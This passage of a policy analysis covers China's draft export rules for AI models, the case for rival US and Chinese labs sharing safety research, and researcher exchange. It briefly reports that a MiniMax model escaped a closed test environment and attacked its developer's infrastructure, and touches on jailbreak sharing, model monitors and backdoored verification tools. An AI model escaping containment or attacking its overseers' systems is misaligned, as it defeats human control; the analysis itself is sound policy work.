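Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the second threshold, as are Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The first threshold, 10²⁶ calculations, is much harder for models like these to reach. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token of text, so Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would pass it only after about 160 trillion tokens. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of the first threshold.

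Under the top-ten condition, an older model can drop out of the restricted group when better ones appear. Which models meet the condition also depends on who ranks them. 荣 places DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, in the top ten, but the best Chinese model ranked twelfth on Artificial Analysis's index in early December.

The draft also bans exports of models of any size trained on "core" state data, the most sensitive category, and requires permission for those trained on "important" data. It bans exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restricts AI tools that help find software flaws.

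Neither the main announcement nor the published answers of the ministry's spokesperson mention model weights. The spokesperson gave a more general test of whether restricted technology moves out of China. Giving a foreign customer the weights of an unreleased model to run on its own computers would normally meet that test, but answering the customer's questions from a server would not.

| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
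|---|---|
| Sells access through an API (a connection for other software), app or website | Outside the controls |
| Has already released it openly | Outside the controls |
| Releases it openly in future | Automatic license |
| Runs it in the developer's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic license |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's computers | Normally needs permission |

The draft is therefore much milder on open models than the July discussions suggested it might be. Releasing weights publicly is easier than selling them privately, so a company that wants foreign customers to run its model has a small extra reason to publish it. The main targets are deals that move technology or control abroad, such as Meta's purchase of Manus, a startup that had moved from China to Singapore. In April 2026, Beijing ordered the companies to undo that purchase.

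Companies would still have to file for a license before releasing a model, although the ministry says that approval will follow almost immediately. Officials would therefore know about releases in advance, and they could later remove the automatic approval without building a new system. The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes this as Beijing making clear that it can stop open releases, even though it isn't doing so now.

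Yuyuan Tantian presents the rules as fairer than American ones because they classify technology by measurable features, not by which country wants it. The thresholds mostly do work this way. But the spokesperson also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. No major Western democracy was among its founders, so the rules could still favor one group of countries over another.

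### How long open releases can last

The draft does not appear to have stopped open releases so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to 玉渊谭天. On November 4, Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of a model well above the parameter threshold. At the Shanghai conference in July, the leaders of Chinese labs reported no government pressure to close their models, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* warns that support for open weights may be less durable than they believe.

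Companies may keep their models closed without a government order. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). A commercial motive is a more likely explanation than the draft catalogue, since Alibaba claims that the new model rivals those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The draft makes open release easy, and Alibaba had already kept an earlier flagship closed.

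Beijing would be more likely to intervene over fear that foreign hackers could turn a model against Chinese banks or power stations than over fear of dissidents. Webster doubts that dissidents would be reason enough, because the state already monitors Chinese internet users closely and the largest models need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted in *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), expects that China may follow the United States in judging models too dangerous to release as they approach the abilities of Mythos.

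At a discussion in May, Chinese legal scholars proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use of the most sensitive frontier models. The October draft includes the filing but limits the ban to a few categories, such as models trained on core state data.

Washington could restrict open-weight models first. Kimi K3's release reopened an American debate over whether to restrict them the way the government restricts chips, according to the risk consultancy AKE Group's *China* (2026). An American ban on using Chinese weights would keep most law-abiding companies from building on them, even though the weights would remain online. Chinese developers would then lose many of the foreign users who make open releases worthwhile.

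Open release will probably continue for models about as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is least certain to continue for the models that governments fear most, those that can break into well-defended systems or speed up AI research. Being first also seems most valuable for these models. An American developer that begins a long training run now can't count on a free Chinese equivalent by the time it finishes, so the prospect of one gives it little reason to slow down.

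## Sharing safety research between rival labs

A narrower kind of openness might work for the dangerous models that governments least want released. American and Chinese labs would tell each other how to test, control and protect AI models, but keep back whatever makes the models more capable. Anthropic and Moonshot would still compete for customers, but if one found that a common safeguard fails, it would tell the other.

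A lab has a selfish reason to share safety research with its rivals, because a catastrophe at one lab could harm all of them. In Gan's model of three racing labs, if a new method makes safety research 25 percent more productive at all three and none of them speeds up, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent. If only the inventor uses the method, the chance falls to about 71.5 percent, because the other two labs are as dangerous as before. (This figure is calculated from Gan's results, assuming each lab contributes a third of the danger.) In this example, more than two thirds of the benefit comes from rivals adopting the method.

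### Four risks of cooperating

The difficulty is that knowledge about safety can also be useful for other things. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four risks:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival more than the leader and so shrink the lead.
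- It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power grid.
- It could let a hostile partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They rate four areas of research against these risks. "Protocols" are agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting accidents, and "infrastructure" is shared software or computing power.

| Area | Makes AI more capable | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
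|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are the easiest areas for cooperation, but they don't advise against cooperating on the other two. Their ratings are judgments rather than measurements. They rate only the risks of cooperation and leave the benefits to later work.

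That omission makes protocols look better than they should. They get the best ratings largely because they record what both sides already know, so a rival learns little from them that is dangerous, but also little that is new. Countries can also use standards to favor their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues mention telecommunications standards that Chinese companies pushed through and benefited from, but they consider such misuse the exception.

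### What a rival would gain

**Evaluation methods.** Testers checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon have to get the best possible performance out of it. The techniques they use can also improve the model in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step," which raised scores on many tasks and is now built into some developers' standing instructions for their models. A rival could therefore gain some capability from shared methods. A test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone trying to develop that skill a way to measure progress.

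Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or hacking also contain expert knowledge that neither government wants to hand over. Werbach points out that both countries want to stop criminals from using AI to find unknown software flaws, but neither is likely to stop looking for them with AI itself. Labs could more easily share tests for false or biased answers. They could also share the software that runs the tests and keep the dangerous questions private. The UK's AI Security Institute already publishes such software, called Inspect.

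If the labs tested each other's models, they would have to let a competitor collect answers, which is the first step in distillation. Open-ended access could give away a lot, but a supervised test of 5,000 questions would give away little because it would yield less than 1 percent as many examples as the 800,000 that DeepSeek used to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models.

A lab that hears about an accident elsewhere can check whether its own systems have the same weakness. For example, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that MiniMax strengthened its defenses after finding that its new model, M4, could break out of a closed test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure.

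A rival would learn from a report like that that such an attack is possible and which defenses failed, but the report would not make the rival's next model better at reasoning or writing software. However, a hacker or another model could learn how to repeat the attack from a full record of the steps the model took in it, so labs might share details of the weakness and the repair but withhold the record.

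Bucknall and colleagues suggest beginning with a common definition of an incident and rules about who should be told of one. This would not give away any capability, but it also would not make anyone report incidents. Public databases rely on news articles, so they miss the accidents that companies keep quiet. A company that fears lawsuits or embarrassment has good reason not to disclose an accident.

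Alignment techniques aim to make a model do what its developers intend. They are probably the most valuable safety knowledge a lab has, but also the hardest to separate from capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare pairs of a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the original model to produce answers that the second model scores higher. This makes the original model less likely to be harmful, but also much better at following instructions, so a rival that learned the technique would gain a more useful product.

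Bucknall and colleagues mention this problem but do not rate alignment as an area. By their criteria, a technique like this one would do badly on the first two risks. Other safety measures give a rival no extra capability. For example, a competitor could copy Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from training data, but would have little commercial reason to do so. Rivals will adopt a safety technique most readily when it also improves their models, but that is also when its inventor has the most reason to keep it secret.

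Joint testing of systems that monitor a model in use may be a reasonable compromise. Bucknall and colleagues think labs could test these monitors together with less risk of helping a rival improve its models than if they tested the models together.

No lab can safely publish exactly how it protects its model weights, but labs could still agree on standards for the hardware that stores the weights, or on ways for an outsider to check the protection without seeing the weights. Countries already develop cryptographic standards together through the International Organization for Standardization while keeping their own systems secret.

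Better security makes a rival's models harder for criminals to steal and for foreign intelligence agencies to examine, without making the models more capable. American officials might see the loss of intelligence as a drawback. Chinese labs that publish their weights also have less to protect. Moonshot needs to guard a model mainly until its release, while Alibaba has to protect a closed model such as Qwen4-Max for as long as it remains valuable.

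A verification tool that measures how much computing power went into a training run does not improve the model, so a rival would gain almost no capability from helping to design it. The tool should also reveal only the fact being checked. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with cameras of an agreed resolution.

One risk of cooperation is that inspectors in a data center might learn how its security works. Another is that a partner might build a hidden flaw into the verification system that lets it fake compliance. Publishing the system's design and paying people to find faults would make such a flaw harder to hide. Chinese and Western scholars are already working together on this subject. For example, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier cooperation to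 examine what the two countries could do.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States helped a more hostile rival with safety during the Cold War. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues, who take the case from *Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 paper by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, give two reasons why the sharing was possible: both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidents that could start a war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

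Washington later became less willing to share. It declined to help China with such locks in the 1990s, and after 2001 it withheld them from Pakistan. More advanced locks were part of the weapon's internal design, so explaining them could have revealed how American warheads worked. Some Pakistanis also suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

Like the more advanced locks, an AI safety technique is harder to share the more closely it is tied to the design of the system. A lab can explain a reporting form or a test for biased answers without saying much about its models, but it can't fully explain how it trained a model to refuse dangerous requests without describing a good part of its training methods.

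Nuclear cooperation has also depended on politics. The United States and China opened a joint center for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement," according to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit. Experts from the two countries still met there in July 2026.

The nuclear case is also easier than the AI case because a lock on a warhead did not help either country build warheads faster, while a better way of controlling AI might encourage labs to build stronger models sooner.

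### Why safer AI could mean faster AI

In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. The baseline threshold is 8.3 percent. When safety research becomes more productive, less danger remains for the extra month to remove. The reduction then falls below the threshold, so the lab speeds up until another month of delay would meet it again.

The table shows what happens if safety research becomes more productive at all three labs.

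| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep the same speed | Computing power labs then choose to spend on capability research | Risk after they speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The labs lose 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain by going faster. This weakens the case for sharing safety research but does not overturn it, because the chance of catastrophe still falls in every row of the table.

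Raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent has a similar effect, lowering the chance of catastrophe to 53.6 percent. Racing labs put the remaining 75 percent into capability research and leave none for serving customers. Five times the computing power increases safety learning per month by only about 62 percent, because Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns.

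The chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1 percent if labs spend the same 25 percent on safety and also follow a common speed limit. Most of the reduction comes from the speed limit, because the chance is 5.8 percent even when labs under the limit spend only 5 percent on safety. In this model, a common speed limit reduces the risk far more than a fivefold increase in safety spending without one.

Like Gan's other results, these depend on assumed numbers and describe labs in one country. Between two countries, sharing a safety technique could also change what governments want by removing one of the best reasons for restraint, the fear of losing control. If researchers found a reliable way to control a superintelligence, officials who had held back out of that fear might start to believe that they could use it to dominate. Their preferences would then shift from a stag hunt toward a prisoner's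 dilemma.

The effect of sharing safety research probably depends on what is shared. A lab that receives an alignment technique sees its work as safer, so it sees less reason to wait. An incident report or a well-designed evaluation may have the opposite effect by showing that the work is more dangerous than the lab believed. To ease competitive pressure, labs should therefore give priority to sharing evidence of danger, even though alignment techniques may do more to prevent an accident.

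### The contact that already exists

American labs have a regular channel for sharing information about risks, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Membership* page also lists Amazon and Meta, so all six members are American. The Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) sets three conditions for joining: the ability to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a record of safety work and a clear intention to contribute. None of these conditions excludes Chinese companies by nationality.

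Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to attack them and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), as well as improved safety procedures. The Forum also plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers. It did not say whether these would include any in China.

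Since then, some members have also used the Forum to defend against Chinese labs. *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (Bloomberg, via The Star, April 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to help one another detect unauthorized distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. The companies have a legitimate interest in stopping unauthorized distillation, but a Chinese lab is unlikely to report its own weaknesses to a group that is investigating Chinese labs.

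The American labs OpenAI and Anthropic also evaluated each other's models in a 2025 pilot exercise. They and Google are planning a body to set safety standards without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

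Bucknall and colleagues note that 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in 2024 under a research institute attached to China's industry ministry. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, also joined American developers that year in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish how they would identify and handle severe risks. The Seoul commitments give them a common starting point, but each company writes and applies its own policy.

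Ma reports that DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risks around the start of December 2026, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax held back some of M4's abilities from the public release and offered them only to a limited number of approved research institutions in China. Holding them back shows some caution, but it also prevents American researchers from testing the full version, which most needs testing.

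Labs in the two countries have much less direct contact with each other. In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization, briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*). Concordia AI does not build frontier models, so it can carry ideas between the labs but can't commit DeepSeek or Moonshot to share anything. There is no public sign that any leading Chinese lab has an arrangement with an American one like those between American labs.

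### Antitrust law, export rules and trade secrets

Competitors who work together may also break antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) identifies four concerns: limiting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information. An agreement to pause development looks most like limiting output. Sharing a list of jailbreaks carries less risk, as long as the companies don't also discuss prices or release dates.

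The law leaves room for cooperation. Gan notes that US Justice Department guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standards work, which means the department weighs their benefits against the harm to competition instead of treating them as automatically illegal. But Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage labs from working together. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what safety cooperation the law permits.

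That fear became more concrete on September 18, 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported that month. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

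The complaint is about speed, not shared safety research, though it may make company lawyers wary of cooperating on either. Exchanging test methods is legally safer than agreeing to slow down, but in Gan's model it reduces the danger much less.

An antitrust waiver would not be enough for cooperation with China, because export law also applies. American researchers who work with foreign partners may have to check them against sanctions lists and confirm that the work involves no controlled items, such as some encryption software. The June 2026 US ban on foreign use of Mythos would have ruled out testing that model jointly with a Chinese lab, and China's October draft could restrict the flaw-finding tools that a joint security test might need.

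Trade secrecy is a problem even where the law allows sharing. The Forum has rules to protect its members' intellectual property, but Felstead found very few public details about how its exchange works. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer legal frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share. Those protections would do little to reassure an American lab that suspects a Chinese partner of copying its models, because the American lab would have trouble enforcing them in China.

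Publishing safety research avoids many of the problems of sharing it privately. American export controls generally don't cover information that is already public, and publication gives all of a lab's competitors the same access. Ordinary evaluation methods, incident definitions and designs for verification tools can reach Chinese labs this way without a special agreement. Working jailbreaks and tests for biological weapons can't be published because criminals would read them too, so labs have to share them privately, where export law, trade secrecy and distrust are the greatest obstacles.

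## Exchange of researchers

Published papers leave out much of what researchers know, such as which experiments failed and which results worry them. Researchers are more likely to share these things with a colleague they have worked with or met at a conference. Supporters of exchange hope that such contact would also make each country slower to assume the worst about the other.

### How contact could ease the pressure

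One benefit would be a more accurate picture of the rival's progress and intentions. In the first stag hunt described earlier, American officials do better by holding back only if they put the chance that China will hold back above 50 percent. Suppose they put it at 40 percent, and American researchers then visit Chinese labs and find no sign of a rush toward superintelligence. If the visitors would find nothing 95 percent of the time when China is holding back, but also 70 percent of the time when it is racing in secret, the officials' new estimate should be

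(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70) = 0.475

This is still too low. If the visitors had good enough access to catch a secret race 70 percent of the time, the estimate would rise to 0.68. These numbers are invented, but a guided tour can't reassure anyone much, because the hosts could stage it whether or not they were racing.

Even a revealing visit can ease competitive pressure only if officials hear what the visitor learned and believe it, and if the news is reassuring. For example, an American who saw Kimi K3 a month before its launch would have come home with more reason to hurry.

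Researchers who train together and review each other's papers may also come to share professional norms, such as not releasing a model before testing whether it helps with biological weapons. A norm like this affects a lab's pace only if the staff will act on it and their managers can't easily replace them. Top researchers have some leverage because they are scarce. But if the norm holds in only one country, labs there will lose time on testing that their rivals in the other country skip.

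Friendships between researchers might also help in a crisis. If an AI system built in one country began attacking computers in the other, an engineer who knew somebody at the lab responsible could ask whether the attack was an accident. Both employers would have to permit an honest conversation, and one of the two would need to be able to reach somebody with authority within hours. Organizers of unofficial talks choose some participants for that kind of access, but organizers of ordinary academic exchanges don't.

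### Joint research

American and Chinese scientists still write many AI papers together. The Diplomat's *The AI Superpower Rivalry* cites a Georgetown University database with 47,715 joint articles. American researchers' next most frequent collaborators are in Britain, with 18,400 joint articles.

The number of joint US-China AI papers rose about fourfold between 2010 and 2021, but growth slowed to 2.1 percent in 2021, according to AI Index figures cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). The same paper links a 2020–2024 fall in the international share of machine learning papers to reduced collaboration between the two countries.

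A falling share can also mean that Chinese researchers are writing more papers with each other. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that the internationally co-authored share of China's papers fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields examined, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. Because the share also fell in fields without military uses, growth in domestic collaboration is a better explanation than policies aimed at particular technologies. Visa delays and the pandemic's travel bans may also have contributed, since they affected every field.

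*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) tries to adjust for growth. It uses 1,992,760 AI papers published from 1990 to 2021, and about 1.24 million other papers that cite them, from the open database OpenAlex. For each year, it builds one network of countries linked by joint papers and another linked by citations.

They then estimated how strong each link would be by chance. A computer generated 500 random networks for each year. In these, every country kept roughly the same number of partner countries and the same total of joint papers, but its partners were otherwise random. The score for a pair of countries is

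*z* = (actual joint papers − average in the random networks) / standard deviation in the random networks

If the random networks averaged 1,000 joint papers with a standard deviation of 400, and the two countries wrote 600, *z* would be −1. A score above 2 counts as an unusually strong tie. Raw counts would favor big countries. In 2021, for example, Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France, which made up 5 percent of its international papers. Tunisia wrote only 52 with France, but that was almost 15 percent of its international papers.

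The United States and China have written more joint AI papers than any other pair of countries since 2008. The number kept rising, but more slowly than would be expected in random networks, and the shortfall became more significant between 2000 and 2021. Citations followed the same pattern. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the reverse. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel grew closer to both, which could make them useful meeting places.

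Hostility can't fully explain this divergence, which Gallo and colleagues call polarization. The two countries began to diverge in the 2000s, long before the American restrictions of 2018. Most of the largest producers of AI research are also diverging from one another, including the largest in the European Union, such as France and Germany, which are allies. Big research communities may need foreign partners less as they grow.

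The study covers AI papers only through 2021, before ChatGPT and the US export controls on advanced chips. Joint papers are also a poor measure of contact between the people leading AI development, because the top American companies keep much of their best research private.

### Where Chinese researchers work

Many Chinese graduates still go to American labs. A leaked list suggested that half the original members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China, and 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) ("Nearly 60 percent of the world's top AI talent took first degrees in China, and 41 percent end up working there"). Few people go the other way. In 2025, one American was working in China for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *In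 race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

The largest recent study of these movements is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. They traced the careers of 10,280 researchers, about 40 percent of those with papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The figures below come from two 2026 articles, Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* and The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers*.

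| Top AI researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| With a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 57% | 69% |

China's gain came mostly from producing more researchers and employing them at home. The figures don't show an exodus of Chinese researchers from American labs. Researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked abroad made up about 20 percent of the whole group in 2022 (43 percent of the 46 percent with Chinese first degrees) and about 18 percent in 2025 (31 percent of 57 percent). Among top researchers in the United States, the share with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points. The study may also understate American strength, because it can't include people at closed labs who have stopped publishing.

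Most Chinese-origin AI researchers already working in the United States stay there. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to China and three had gone elsewhere.

American labs employ many people who understand both research communities. They could help each side interpret the other, but suspicion discourages them from trying. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Researchers who feel this way have good reason not to contact former classmates at Chinese labs such as DeepSeek.

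### The China Initiative

Much of this suspicion dates from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in November 2018 to stop the theft of American technology. Prosecutors brought more than 20 cases against scientists of Chinese descent under the program, most of which ended in acquittals or hung juries, according to Physics World. In 2021, they charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, with hiding links to the Chinese government. They later dropped every charge, but by then Chen had lost his research group, The Columbian reports. The department closed the program in early 2022, acknowledging a perception that it treated people of Chinese origin as disloyal.

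Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) used the publication database Scopus to study Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before the China Initiative. The average quality of their papers and of their co-authors fell after it began. The US government introduced other restrictions in 2018, so the initiative may not account for the whole decline.

American research suffered as well. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating health scientists over foreign ties, those with Chinese collaborators became less productive than colleagues with partners in other countries, according to a study covered by Scientific American. The citation impact of their work fell by 10 percent, ABC 17 News reported. A separate working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research found no clear winner from the two countries' restrictions on scientific exchange, according to Fortune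 (2024).

These studies show harm to science, mostly in fields outside AI. None measured whether less contact made officials more fearful, the effect that matters for competitive pressure.

### Newer limits

Barriers to Chinese researchers remained after the initiative ended. A 2020 order still bars Chinese graduate students with certain military ties from entering the United States. In 2025 a bill, the Stop CCP VISAs Act, proposed barring all Chinese students. Stan reports that the Trump administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, the main permit for skilled foreign workers.

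Beijing has focused on limiting travel by senior people in AI. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. On September 15, 2026, China introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to its industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the government had been limiting foreign travel by leading staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of the year. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also need permission to travel abroad, even for short trips.

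The Chinese limits probably do more than the American ones to prevent exchanges from easing competitive pressure, because they affect founders, who have far more influence over how fast Moonshot or OpenAI moves than a student who can't get an American visa. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an analyst in Singapore suggested that founders and elite researchers might still be able to cross borders while students and mid-career engineers became less mobile. China's founders now need official permission to do so.

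Conferences have barely survived as a channel for exchange. KrASIA reported that ByteDance was a top-tier sponsor of NeurIPS in San Diego in December 2025 and had a recruiting booth there. In March 2026 the conference's new handbook appeared to bar papers from many organizations under American sanctions, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. Caixin Global (2026) reported that senior researchers resigned from their conference roles and that the China Computer Federation called for a boycott. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) reports that China's main science association said it would stop paying for scholars to attend and stop counting NeurIPS papers in its evaluations.

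NeurIPS (2026) apologized and corrected the policy, explaining that it had linked to a sanctions tool covering far more organizations than the law required it to exclude. This year's main meeting opens in Sydney on December 6, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris, so researchers can take part without an American visa. The dispute lasted only days, but it showed how easily a legal mistake can look hostile when neither side trusts the other.

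### What Cold War exchanges achieved

The Pugwash conferences brought American and Soviet scientists together during the Cold War, a more dangerous rivalry than the current one between the US and China. The first took place in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Participants spoke as individuals, although Soviet scientists needed official approval to attend.

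Their clearest contribution was to spread technical ideas. In 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests. Both governments took up the idea but couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, so the 1963 test ban treaty did not ban underground tests.

Pugwash participants also debated missile defense. American scientists argued that defenses would push the other side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders rejected this at first, and Premier Alexei Kosygin still argued for missile defense at a summit in 1967, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting it. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista partly credits contacts between scientists for the change. Some Soviet participants held high positions in the Academy of Sciences and could take an argument to the leadership. Cost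 and fear of American technology also gave Moscow reasons to agree.

Pugwash also provided a personal channel during the Vietnam War. In 1967 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor advising the US government, used two Frenchmen he had met through a Pugwash gathering to carry a message to Hanoi. One of them, Raymond Aubrac, was an old friend of Ho Chi Minh. They delivered the message, but peace talks did not follow.

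Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes a much closer exchange in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016). In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union collapsed, the heads of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited one another. Their scientists later ran physics experiments together. Once they trusted each other, they also worked on securing Russia's plutonium and enriched uranium.

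This work made the world safer, but it followed political change rather than causing it. Mikhail Gorbachev had already eased relations with Washington before the 1988 tests, and the later visits were possible because the Cold War had ended. When relations worsened again over Ukraine, Russia ended most of the nuclear security work in late 2014, despite two decades of friendships between scientists at the laboratories.

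Pugwash is the better test for AI because it operated at the height of the rivalry. It helped with particular problems, but the superpowers kept adding to their arsenals for most of the next three decades. AI researchers may have even less influence over the pace of development, since many work for companies with investors and release dates, and few advise heads of government.

### The know-how that people carry

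The main objection to exchange is that researchers take know-how home. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, worries most about tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking. A rival can't get this knowledge by downloading a model.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he wrote widely cited papers with leading researchers, and returned to China to start the company in 2023. Beyond AI, Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* uses more than 600,000 papers in chemistry, physics and the life sciences to examine how much returning scientists have contributed to China's scientific rise.

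In Gan's model of a leading country and a follower, a long lead is safer. If that is right, helping the follower catch up gives up some of that safety.

Espionage is a separate danger. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. But Ding was a long-term employee with access to Google's internal network, and a scientist visiting for a week to discuss safety tests would not have that access.

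Defenders of exchange reply that restrictions send know-how to the rival too. The classic case is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology. The US government revoked his security clearance in 1950, held him in the country for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the missile program. *Chinese scientists leaving US, study finds* (Zhou, 2024), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, describes a study of departures between 2010 and 2021 that named the China Initiative as one reason scientists of Chinese descent were leaving the United States. Ma wants Washington to repeal the 2020 order on graduate students because American progress depends heavily on Chinese talent.

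However, restrictions only partly explain why more Chinese researchers stay home. Ma told reporters that pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot is now "pretty comparable" to pay in Silicon Valley. The Hoover Institution (2026) examined the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that over half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States went back, however long they had stayed. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the study's conclusion that visa curbs and export controls alone can't close the talent gap. The study also weakens the reply, because American openness would not have brought in many of these researchers either.

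Both arguments are mainly about long-term migration. Since 87 of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers stayed, admitting Chinese graduates has probably strengthened the American lead more than weakened it. But that success also gives Beijing a reason to keep its best people at home, which adds to the rivalry. Short visits by senior researchers would transfer less know-how and give their leaders a better picture of the other side, but Beijing now requires permission for these trips.

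## Talks between governments and between experts

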